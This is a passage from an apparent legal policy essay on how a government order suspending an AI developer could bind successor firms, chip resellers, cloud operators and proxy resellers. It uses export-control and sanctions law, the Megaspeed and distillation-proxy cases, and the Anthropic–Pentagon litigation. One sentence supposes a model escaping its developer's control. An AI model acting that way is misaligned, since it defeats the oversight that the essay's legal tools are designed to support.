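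Davis Polk's main argument still seems right. OFAC published no percentage when it found that Kerimov kept an interest in Heritage, and it then treated that interest as reaching Prosperity further down the chain. Applying the 50 percent rule to Prosperity's nominal owners would have given the wrong answer. A stake of half or more still proves that a company is blocked, but a company may now be blocked even if the stake is smaller, at least where a blocked person once owned it or supplied its money.

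A suspension order could avoid this dispute by explicitly setting two tests. Every supplier would apply the fixed ownership percentage. A supplier would also have to refuse any customer that it knew, or had reason to know, the target still directed, whatever the share register showed. Small operators could then rely on a simple rule without giving firms like GVA a defense.

### Related persons, active concert and successors

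Control tests work only if the target still exists and is directing someone else. But a target can disappear and leave its business to a new company. US law has three ways to deal with this.

In export enforcement, BIS can issue a denial order, which bars a person from taking part in exports subject to the EAR and bars others from helping. Unlike an Entity List entry, a denial order can name a US person. Under section 766.23 of the regulations, BIS can extend the order to people related to the denied person by ownership, control, affiliation, a position of responsibility or "other connection in the conduct of trade or business". The connection may arise after BIS issued the original order.

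BIS must find that extending the order to a related person is needed to prevent evasion. It normally has to give that person notice and a chance to object, but not when it issues a temporary denial order without hearing the other side. On appeal, the person may argue only that it is not related or that the extension isn't needed to prevent evasion. BIS therefore doesn't have to prove that the new company has broken any export rule.

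The phrase "other connection" is much broader than ownership and could cover a buyer that took over the target's customers. But BIS still has to name each related person. It also needs grounds for the original order, usually a violation or the threat of one, and there may be neither in a developer's case.

The second device is the ordinary court injunction. Under Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone "in active concert or participation" with any of them, provided they have actual notice of it. A government lawyer could therefore email a copy to a company that was about to take over a training run. If the company went ahead in order to help the target evade the injunction, the court could punish it for contempt.

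Rule 65(d) covers an outsider only if it is helping someone whom the injunction binds. A company that independently does the same forbidden thing is not in contempt, even if it has read the injunction. The rule also applies only to court orders, so an agency that issued a suspension order would have to obtain an injunction before it could use the rule.

Drafters often try to cover restructured companies by adding "successors and assigns" to an order. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), a clothing company objected to those words in a National Labor Relations Board order to stop unfair labour practices. The Supreme Court left them in, but held that they did not automatically bind everyone who might buy the business. A successor was bound if the company was using it to evade the order, or if it was in active concert with the company. The Court also mentioned a new firm that was merely a "disguised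 continuance" of the old one. An independent buyer whose rights no court had considered could not be punished for contempt.

In *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973) the Court went further, holding that the Board could order the genuine buyer of a soft-drinks business to reinstate a worker the seller had illegally dismissed, and to share liability for his lost pay. The buyer knew about the illegal dismissal when it took over the business, and carried on the business without interruption. It had a hearing before the Board issued the order.

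The phrase "successors and assigns" is worth including but probably adds little by itself. A drafter would do better to record in the order which connections make a company a successor, give buyers notice of the order before they complete a deal, and provide a quick hearing for any buyer that says it is independent.

### Inspur and Honor

Successor wording does little to reach subsidiaries that already exist, as the Inspur case shows. In March 2025, two years after it listed the parent, BIS added six more of Inspur's subsidiaries, including companies in its server business. The parent's entry had not covered them because they were legally separate companies. They were not successors either, because the parent had not sold or closed anything.

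BIS could have used a related-person order only if it had issued a denial order against Inspur. Inspur's ownership of the subsidiaries would then have been enough of a connection, and BIS could have named them in the same document, though it would still have had to find them. For every subsidiary that Inspur owned by half or more, an automatic ownership rule would have worked better than any of the three devices.

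Honor presents the opposite problem, because Huawei actually sold it. In November 2020, eighteen months after BIS first listed Huawei, Huawei announced that it was selling Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a consortium of Honor dealers and a company backed by the Shenzhen city government. Huawei said it would keep no shares and take no part in management. By January 2021, Honor was announcing deals with American chip suppliers that could not freely supply Huawei.

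Some members of Congress wanted Honor on the Entity List. In September 2021 *The Washington Post* reported that officials had split evenly, with Defense and Energy in favour and Commerce and State against. The committee needed a majority to list a company, so a tie meant Honor would not be added.

Honor's staff and phone designs came from Huawei, and its new owners included Huawei's dealers. If there had been a denial order, BIS could perhaps have argued that these links amounted to an "other connection" in trade. But the buyers paid for the business, and a court applying *Regal Knitwear* would probably not have called Honor a disguised continuance without evidence that Huawei still gave instructions. The evidence under OFAC's red flags is mixed. The sale took place under pressure from the restrictions and went to close associates, but it had an obvious purpose, since Honor could not buy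 chips while Huawei owned it.

Whether Honor escaped depends on what the listing was for. If BIS wanted to weaken Huawei, the listing succeeded by making it sell Honor, a large phone business. But the sale defeated that purpose if the aim was to keep American chips from a particular group of engineers. A suspension order against an AI developer is usually more like the second case, because a dangerous model does not become safer when someone else owns it.

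### A new company with the same engineers

Suppose the government suspends a developer called Alder. Within a month its chief scientist and 80 engineers resign and join Birch, a new company whose investors have never held a share in Alder. Birch buys Alder's weights, takes over its contracts for computing power, and resumes the training run from the last saved copy.

*The New York Times* reported in 2024 that former executives of Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer company, had started a server maker, Nettrix, about six months after BIS listed Sugon in 2019. Nettrix became one of China's largest makers of AI servers and worked with American technology companies. BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, more than five years after it was founded.

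The 50 percent rule doesn't cover Birch, because Alder owns none of it. The British control test might, if the order had named Alder's chief scientist as well as Alder and he now ran Birch. If the order named only Alder, the question would be whether Alder, perhaps by now an empty shell, could direct Birch. It probably couldn't. The other tools depend on what moved:

| What Birch takes from Alder | Tool most likely to reach it | What the tool misses |
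|---|---|---|
| Weights on an American operator's machines | A freeze, under which an unauthorised transfer has no effect | Copies already held abroad, and any model Birch trains from scratch |
| Contracts for computing power | The same freeze, since contract rights are usually property | New contracts that Birch signs for itself |
| Engineers who are still helping Alder | An injunction, if they have notice of it | Engineers who have really left and work independently |
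| The business as a whole | A related-person order or successor wording | A genuine buyer that did not know of the order |

The freeze is the strongest tool here because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The operator keeps the weights and refuses to assign the contract. An order that only forbade Alder to train would be much weaker, because Birch could say that Alder had stopped, as the government wanted, and that Birch was an independent company pursuing its own business.

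If the government cannot freeze property, it could attach the restriction to the weights. Anyone who knowingly received them from Alder, or trained a model from them, would come under the same restrictions. The government would not have to show that Birch was a front, that Birch had paid too little or that Alder still gave it instructions. Birch's investors could read the order before they bought, so they would have little reason to say it surprised them. The restriction still wouldn't reach a copy on a server that nobody in the government's jurisdiction supplied or controlled.

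Engineers who move from Alder to Birch are a harder case, because people change jobs all the time and a rule that treated every company hiring Alder's staff as Alder's successor would make even the most junior of them unemployable. The government might reasonably treat the move of a whole team as a red flag and ask the cloud operator to check whether Birch was using Alder's weights, code or training data. If Birch had started again without them, it would have lost months of work and a great deal of money, and that delay may be the most the government could get from an order against Alder. To stop Birch as well, officials would need evidence about Birch's own training run, or a rule that restricted such runs for every developer.

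## Binding resellers and cloud operators

Birch could also have rented its machines through a reseller. The company that owned the chips would then have had a contract only with the reseller, and might never have heard of Birch or Alder. A suspension order has to bind such sellers and specify what happens to one that unknowingly serves the target. OFAC and BIS treat these sellers differently, and in November 2026 BIS issued a rule specifically on rented chips.

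### When ignorance is a defence

OFAC forbids indirect as well as direct dealings with blocked parties. If an American cloud operator rents machines to a reseller in Malaysia, which rents them to a blocked developer, the operator has indirectly supplied the developer with a service. OFAC can impose a civil penalty on the operator even if the reseller lied, because civil liability doesn't depend on fault. Fault does affect the size of the penalty, and in a criminal case prosecutors must prove a wilful violation. The reseller isn't a US person, but it has caused one to break the sanctions, so OFAC can pursue it too.

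Some sanctions programmes are milder. Under the Iran regulations, an American who exports goods to a third country breaks the ban only if he knows, or has reason to know, that they are meant for Iran.

The EAR use both approaches. An exporter needs a licence if the purchaser, a consignee or the end-user is on the Entity List, whether or not the exporter has noticed the listing. This requirement probably doesn't cover a listed developer that only rents time on someone else's chips. BIS restricts that kind of access through controls on what the chips are used for, and many of these apply only to a supplier with "knowledge".

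Knowledge in this sense includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS also infers knowledge when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. Its red flags show companies which facts it expects them to notice. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes one from May 2025, when BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider raised a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses if the provider trained AI models for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

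If a suspension order used strict liability, a small operator could be fined over a customer's customer it had no way to discover, so it might stop selling to resellers altogether. A knowledge standard would give the operator a reason not to ask about its customers. BIS's new rule keeps the knowledge standard but makes it risky for a supplier not to ask.

### Who the remote-access rule restricts

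BIS released the rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. An article in National Law Review (2026) describes the trade the rule was meant to stop. Export rules barred companies based in China from buying the best AI chips but seemed to let them rent the same chips abroad. Operators built data centres in Southeast Asia to serve these companies, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the chips.

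The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre in any foreign country if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power "to or for" certain companies. Chips installed in an American data centre have not been exported, so, as National Law Review notes, the rule does not cover renting them out, even to a Chinese company.

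A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries besides Macau, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS had already used this test for chip exports. The requirement dates from November 17, 2023, according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

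The ultimate-parent test covers a whole corporate group without naming any of its members. Unlike OFAC's 50 percent rule, it covers sister companies, so two companies with the same Chinese parent are both restricted, wherever they operate. A suspension order against one developer could likewise cover every company with the same ultimate parent.

However, a Chinese developer's owners could move its headquarters by putting a new holding company in Singapore at the top of the group and running it from there. BIS partly anticipated this. Suppliers must collect information on whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a data centre's customers, which BIS says is meant to prevent avoidance through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". But the licence requirement itself refers only to headquarters. Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), interprets the wording on customer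 checks as widening "ultimate parent" to include control, and Jones Day describes the rule as covering companies that people in those countries own or control. A drafter should put the control test in the restriction itself, so that suppliers don't have to infer it from a note about record-keeping.

The words "to or for" cover work done through someone else. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) lists three situations that BIS describes, in which a data-centre customer that is not itself restricted trains an AI model for a restricted company, takes part in the training, or merely provides models to such a company. If a start-up in Jakarta rents 1,000 chips to train a model on commission for a company in Beijing, the data centre is providing computing power "for" the Beijing company.

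The term "providing" models is very broad. A European developer with one Chinese customer might provide a model to a restricted company while using nearly all its rented chips for others. It is unclear how much of that computing power BIS would count.

### Counting to 12 million

BIS set the threshold at more than 12 million "aggregate total processing performance". Total processing performance, or TPP, measures how fast a chip can do the arithmetic that AI models need. The basic operation is a multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula is:

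TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

The speed is the peak that the manufacturer claims. An Nvidia H100 working with 8-bit numbers can do about 989.5 trillion of these operations a second, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so it takes 758 H100s to pass the threshold. National Law Review gives figures for newer hardware:

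| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four racks are a small part of a modern data centre. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS declined to enforce and has now rescinded, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the TPP of four racks.

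TPP measures speed, not total computing. A company that rents 750 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, although it gets six times as much computing as one that rents 1,500 for a month. A suspension order aimed at a training run could close this gap by counting chip-hours (chips multiplied by hours of use) as well as chips.

BIS counts the power that restricted companies can use at one data centre or across "linked" centres. Centres are linked if a physical or digital network lets them work together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between two connected buildings. A customer might still avoid it by renting from several unconnected operators, as these examples with H100s show:

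| Arrangement | Aggregate TPP | Result under section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 800 chips at one centre | 12,665,600 | Above the threshold |
| It rents 400 at each of two linked centres | 12,665,600 | Above the threshold |
| It rents 500 from each of three unlinked operators | 7,916,000 at each | Below it at all three, although the total is 23,748,000 |
| Two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 each at one centre | 6,332,800 each | Unclear |

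The last result is unclear because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out, the rule is ambiguous about whether operators must add up the power they provide to separate restricted customers.

Renting from three unlinked operators would make it harder to train a single large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. Running a finished model for customers would be less affected, since each site could handle its own share of the requests. If the company connected the three sites with its own software, they might become linked, because the definition includes digital connections. Each operator would then be part of a group above the threshold, but it would probably not have "knowledge" of this unless the company told it or it noticed the traffic.

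BIS says that an older control, section 744.23(a)(3), also applies when a restricted company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. There appears to be no minimum size. If a Chinese company rented 300 of the 500 H100s in a small centre, the older control would apply because the company would have 60 percent of the capacity, even though it would use only 4.7 million TPP.

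### What suppliers must ask and pass on

The new requirement depends on what the supplier knows, so BIS explains how a supplier can show that it didn't know of a restricted use. The supplier must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them, and be able to give it to BIS. If the centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the problem before going ahead. Red Flag 29 likewise counts an unanswered question against the customer.

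The licence requirement can also arise after delivery. If a data centre starts using its chips to provide restricted access, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, even though the chips stay where they are, and whoever has them then needs a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that BIS made no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

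An operator that bought its chips second-hand might not know about this licence requirement. Section 744.24(e) therefore requires anyone who supplies covered chips without a licence to notify the recipient. According to Jones Day, the notice must say that anyone who uses or transfers the chips to provide restricted companies with computing power above the threshold must get a licence. Another article in National Law Review (2026) adds that the supplier must tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on customer checks.

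A recipient that resells the chips is usually making another reexport or in-country transfer, so it should have to notify the next buyer too. The warning can therefore reach several successive owners of the hardware, but it doesn't automatically reach those who rent computing time. A reseller that rents machines from an operator never receives the chips, so nobody appears to owe it a notice. Katten recommends contract terms that would help, in which the operator forbids restricted use and resale and reserves the right to audit, suspend or terminate the service. A suspension order could require such terms in every contract for more than a set number of chips.

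Data centres that already served restricted companies in "significant volume" have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that an operator must have received the licence by then, not just applied for it. BIS will decide applications case by case. It did not define "significant volume", though WilmerHale think it had the 12 million threshold in mind.

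Ninety days would be far too long for a suspension order, because the target could use that time to finish its training run, though it may be a reasonable time for an operator to sort out hundreds of existing contracts. The order could require operators to cut off the named target immediately and allow extra time only for customers whose ownership they still have to check.

BIS also left out computing used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or content, as long as the supplier files a report. A similar exception would let a suspended developer keep an ordinary shopping site running. But an operator that rents out whole machines often can't see what programs they are running, so the developer could claim the exception while training models unless someone inspected the work.

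### Had BIS already restricted rented computing?

The main objection to the rule is that renting out computing power is a service, whereas the EAR govern commodities, software and technology. BIS took this view in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

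BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which had not become law by November 18, the day before the new rule took effect. WilmerHale thinks this support suggests that BIS believed it needed a new statute, and finds it unclear whether BIS has the power to impose everything in the rule.

BIS has a better argument if it says it is regulating the chips. The Export Control Reform Act defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. An operator in Malaysia that switches from serving local banks to training models for a Chinese company has arguably changed the end use of its chips. This argument doesn't depend on whether the Chinese company "receives" anything, so BIS also avoids the dispute over whether access to a model is a "release" of technology.

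The argument is much weaker for services that began before the rule. If an operator has rented the same chips to the same Chinese company since 2024, it is hard to see what the "transfer" would be, because nothing has changed. WilmerHale note that the rule does not identify which prohibition these operators would need a licence to overcome.

BIS argues that renting to these companies was already restricted. Since 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. In the new rule, BIS says that "for" has always covered companies that buy the chips for delivery elsewhere or remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing power, as well as companies that receive the chips. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

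"For an entity" is wider than "to an entity", and a data centre built solely to serve one Chinese developer is arguably buying chips for that developer. But the phrase doesn't mention remote use or a 50 percent share. BIS's earlier statements also make its reading look new. In May 2025 it described training models for Chinese companies as a red flag for weapons and military-intelligence uses. That would have been an odd description if such training already required a licence whenever the Chinese company was the main user. BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026 said that the 2023 requirement was still in force, but it did not mention renting, and it told bona fide data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips.

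BIS had regulated remote access in other ways. In January, a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) required applicants for certain licences to show that the company receiving the chips would screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones. Such a condition is much easier to defend because the applicant accepts it in exchange for the licence.

BIS seems to have a reasonable case for regulating future shipments and real changes of use, but a poor one for penalising operators that relied on its earlier opinions. A suspension order should therefore state a cloud operator's duties and their start date. Otherwise, officials would have to argue that an old export rule had always included these duties.

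### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips and allegedly either let Chinese companies use them or re-exported them to China, according to an October 2025 *New York Times* investigation relayed in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm. It denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China.

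The two allegations raise different legal questions. If Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China without a licence, it broke the EAR. If it kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, the case would depend heavily on BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 control. If 7Road was still Megaspeed's ultimate parent when suppliers shipped chips after November 17, 2023, the suppliers needed a licence even for delivery to Singapore. If an independent owner outside China had taken over by then, the deliveries might have been lawful, and investigators would have to look at what happened to the chips afterwards.

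Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. That article and Business Standard's *Explained* both report that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the next month. But BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 23, 2026, seventeen months later.

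During those months, Nvidia's decision did not bind anyone else. A distributor with Nvidia servers in stock might not have known about it, and would have found nothing by searching the Entity List for Megaspeed. BIS could have sent is-informed letters to the suppliers in Nvidia's records, but that would have risked alerting Megaspeed to the investigation.

BIS listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the same time. A Commerce official said all of them had some link to Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A clerk would not have connected three of them (Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions and Speedmatrix) to Megaspeed by name. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had known its client and whether it had been selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies". The question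 is fair, but Nvidia's records would mainly show who bought the chips and where they went. Nvidia would have needed information from Megaspeed to find out who later logged in to them.

The listing restricts new supplies, so it does not by itself turn off chips that Megaspeed already has. Section 744.24 might do more if Megaspeed provides restricted companies with computing power above the threshold. If any of the chips were exported without a required licence, using, financing or servicing them is also banned. *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (Snyder, 2025) traces the ban on financing and servicing to General Prohibition 10 of the EAR. These bans could make it hard for Megaspeed to keep its lenders and repair firms, even those that never sold it a chip.

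### Reselling access to a model

A restricted company that wants to use someone else's AI model instead of renting chips can do so through a proxy account. A reseller opens the account in its own name or a false one and uses it to pass on other people's requests. The model's developer sees the reseller's account and may not know who is making the requests.

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China and some other countries, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it tried to stop this by changing its terms of service to bar companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places, wherever they operated. This was a private version of an ownership rule, and Anthropic could adopt it without proving that any particular subsidiary had done something wrong.

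The terms did not stop customers who lied. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. By its account, the developers used commercial proxy services that resell access to its models, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The network mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests, and when Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

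The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused. If they are roughly right, they show why checking accounts one at a time works poorly. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic said it found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared internet addresses and similar requests. An ownership check at sign-up would have helped only if the reseller had told the truth about its customers.

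An order that forbids a developer to serve a named company should therefore say what the developer must do about proxies. It could require the developer to close accounts it knows are serving the target and to look for others that share their payment details, internet addresses or patterns of use. It would be unreasonable to make the developer strictly liable for every answer that reached the target through a proxy's account, since even a careful developer would miss some.

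### What each seller can see

Sellers in a supply chain know different things about the final user, so they can't all carry the same duties. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that cloud operators often share machines among several customers and move work between sites, which makes it harder to tell who is using which machines.

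| Seller | What it can usually see | What it may not see | Duty it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker or distributor | The buyer, the delivery address and the number of chips | Who uses the chips after delivery | Get the buyer's customer-check records and pass on a notice |
| Data-centre operator | Which customer has which machines, for how long, and who pays | The customer's own customers, and often the work itself | Check the ownership of large customers, record their use and cut off the target |
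| Reseller of computing time | Its customer's contact, payment and login details | Owners hidden behind nominees, and machines rented elsewhere | Identify its customers and pass the same terms on to them |
| Developer selling access to a model | Requests, answers and patterns across accounts | The person behind a proxy account | Look for connected accounts and close them |

Every seller could have a duty to refuse the named target and any company at least half owned by the target. The government could enforce this duty without proof of fault, as OFAC does, because a seller can search for a name and ask a direct customer for its share register. It should reduce or waive the penalty if the seller made proper checks but the customer gave it false documents.

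For anyone further down the chain, a knowledge standard is fairer. The order could presume knowledge when a reseller refuses to identify its large customers, as section 744.24 does when a data centre won't provide its records. An honest reseller may not want to give an operator its customer list, because the operator could approach those customers directly. The reseller could instead send the names to the government, or to an auditor who would tell the operator only whether any of them was restricted.

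Each reseller should also have to put the restriction in its contracts and require its own customers to do the same. The operator that owns the machines could then suspend a reseller's service without first finding out which of several companies down the chain had broken the terms. To protect the reseller's other customers, the operator should have to ask the reseller to cut off the target first, and close the reseller's whole account only if it refused or took too long. During a training run, a few hours might be too long.

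None of these duties would reveal a target that rented 500 chips from each of three unrelated operators under three names. Each operator would see a medium-sized customer with acceptable papers. Operators could report large rentals to the government, including the customer's ultimate parent, the number of chips and the dates, so that officials could add them up. BIS already requires monthly reports from some suppliers that ship chips to US-owned customers in Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, so the paperwork would be familiar. But monthly reports would be too slow to catch a short training run, so officials would need the figures within days. They would also need to recognise that the three names belonged to the same target, and they could do this from ownership records only if the target had reported its ownership truthfully.

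## Whether these powers can reach a domestic developer

The government could require a cloud operator to report its large rentals only if a law authorized it to. A drafter can copy OFAC's ownership rule or BIS's customer checks almost word for word, but the powers behind them come from statutes that Congress wrote for foreign threats and exports. Neither statute clearly covers Alder, the developer whose engineers left for Birch, if it is an American company that trains its models in Texas with American staff.

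### The foreign threat and the foreign interest

Most OFAC sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He can then block property or forbid dealings in it, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in that property.

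Alder might fall outside the statute on both counts. Officials could point to a foreign threat if they feared that Chinese hackers would use its model, but not if they feared that the model would escape Alder's control, because that threat would come from Texas. And because Alder's cash, servers and weights belong to an American company, officials would also have to find a foreigner with an interest in them.

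Courts have read "interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let OFAC freeze the assets of an Illinois charity because the foreigners it was meant to help had a beneficial interest in its money. The government might argue that a foreign shareholder has a similar interest in Alder. But freezing Alder because a fund in Singapore owned 3 percent of it would fit awkwardly with OFAC's 50 percent rule, and the same reasoning would let the President freeze almost any large American company.

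IEEPA is a much better fit for a foreign developer. The Harvard Law Review notes that OFAC's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services. If the President ordered American operators to stop serving a developer in Shenzhen, he could probably satisfy both requirements.

Even then, the Berman Amendment, which Legion LegalTech cites in its lawsuit, would stop the president from using IEEPA to regulate the import or export of "informational materials". Congress was thinking of things like books, films and news. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Commerce Department restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

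Whether the exemption protects an AI model may depend on what the order restricts. Anyone can download published weights, so they resemble a publication, although a judge could decide that they work more like a machine. A chatbot's answer is ordinary text, but OFAC has long limited the exemption to material that exists when the parties make their deal, and the answer doesn't exist until the user asks for it. The exemption would matter much less for an order to stop a training run, because training doesn't involve importing or exporting anything.

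### Export controls inside the United States

BIS can't put Alder on the Entity List, and its June letter to Anthropic depended on a disputed reading of "export". Harvard Law Review considers whether BIS could instead have added the models to its list of controlled items. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would have created a category for model weights.

Even if BIS brought the category back, Alder could still train its next model and sell access to Americans. The EAR also exclude widely disseminated software, an exclusion that Harvard Law Review calls a "plausible out" for Anthropic. It seems a better fit for a developer that has published its weights than for one like Anthropic, whose customers never receive them.

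### Notice, evidence and a chance to reply

Alder could also invoke the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process. That usually means telling the owner why and giving it a chance to respond.

In February 2006 OFAC froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while investigating whether it was funding Hamas. KindHearts challenged the freeze, and in 2009 a federal judge ruled that OFAC had violated due process by not properly explaining the basis for the freeze or giving the charity a meaningful chance to respond. He also held that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, so OFAC needed a warrant based on probable cause. A suspension order that made a cloud operator hold an American developer's weights could face the same objection.

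An American company keeps these rights even if its owners are foreign. Ralls, a Delaware company with Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon, and in 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell them. Two years later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government should have given Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but the ruling did not return the projects to Ralls.

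On August 18, 2026, the same court applied these principles to the Pentagon's public list of "Chinese military companies". It found that Hesai, a Chinese company on the list, had suffered damage to its reputation and lost its eligibility for some government contracts, which together were enough to require due process. Nine days later, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on the Hesai ruling in a case brought by Anthropic (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

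The government can sometimes act first and hear the company afterwards. Lin gives the example of a suspected terrorist group that would move its money if OFAC warned it. A developer could copy its weights to a foreign server in hours, so officials would have a good argument for freezing the weights without warning. Their argument would be weaker for a training run with two months left, since they could give Alder a few days to reply before stopping it. Either way, the order should record why waiting was unsafe and include the unclassified evidence, or promise it by a fixed date.

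### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's case against the Defense Department tested these protections on an American AI developer. In late 2025 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow its Claude models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

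On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

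The formal paperwork followed on March 3 under two procurement statutes: 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the Secretary exclude risky suppliers from national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The section 3252 letter also covered products and services from Anthropic's subsidiaries and affiliates, so the Pentagon didn't have to list each company. The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

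The four measures affected different people:

| Measure | Who had to stop dealing with Anthropic | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's announcement | All federal agencies | Unlawful, according to Lin |
| Hegseth's announcement | Military contractors, even in their private business | Unlawful, according to Lin |
| Section 3252 designation | Buyers and contractors for national security systems | Unlawful, according to Lin |
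| FASCSA designation | The Defense Department, and contractors in their work for it | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit |

Hegseth's announcement came closest to a sanctions freeze. Under it, a company that sold boots to the Army would have had to stop using Claude to write its advertisements. The government's lawyers admitted that no statute allowed this and argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. Lin called the ban a "secondary boycott" and held that it was a real order because contractors who ignored it could lose future work.

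### Two courts and two definitions

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this as covering secret attacks, but Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. The evidence also showed that Anthropic could not access or change a model after the Pentagon had installed it.

Lin also found procedural faults. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he had only asserted that none were available. He had also given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and the government had shown no urgency that would excuse this. Finally, she held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote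 to Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal, which he would have been unlikely to tell a company he suspected of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge to the FASCSA designation separately. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

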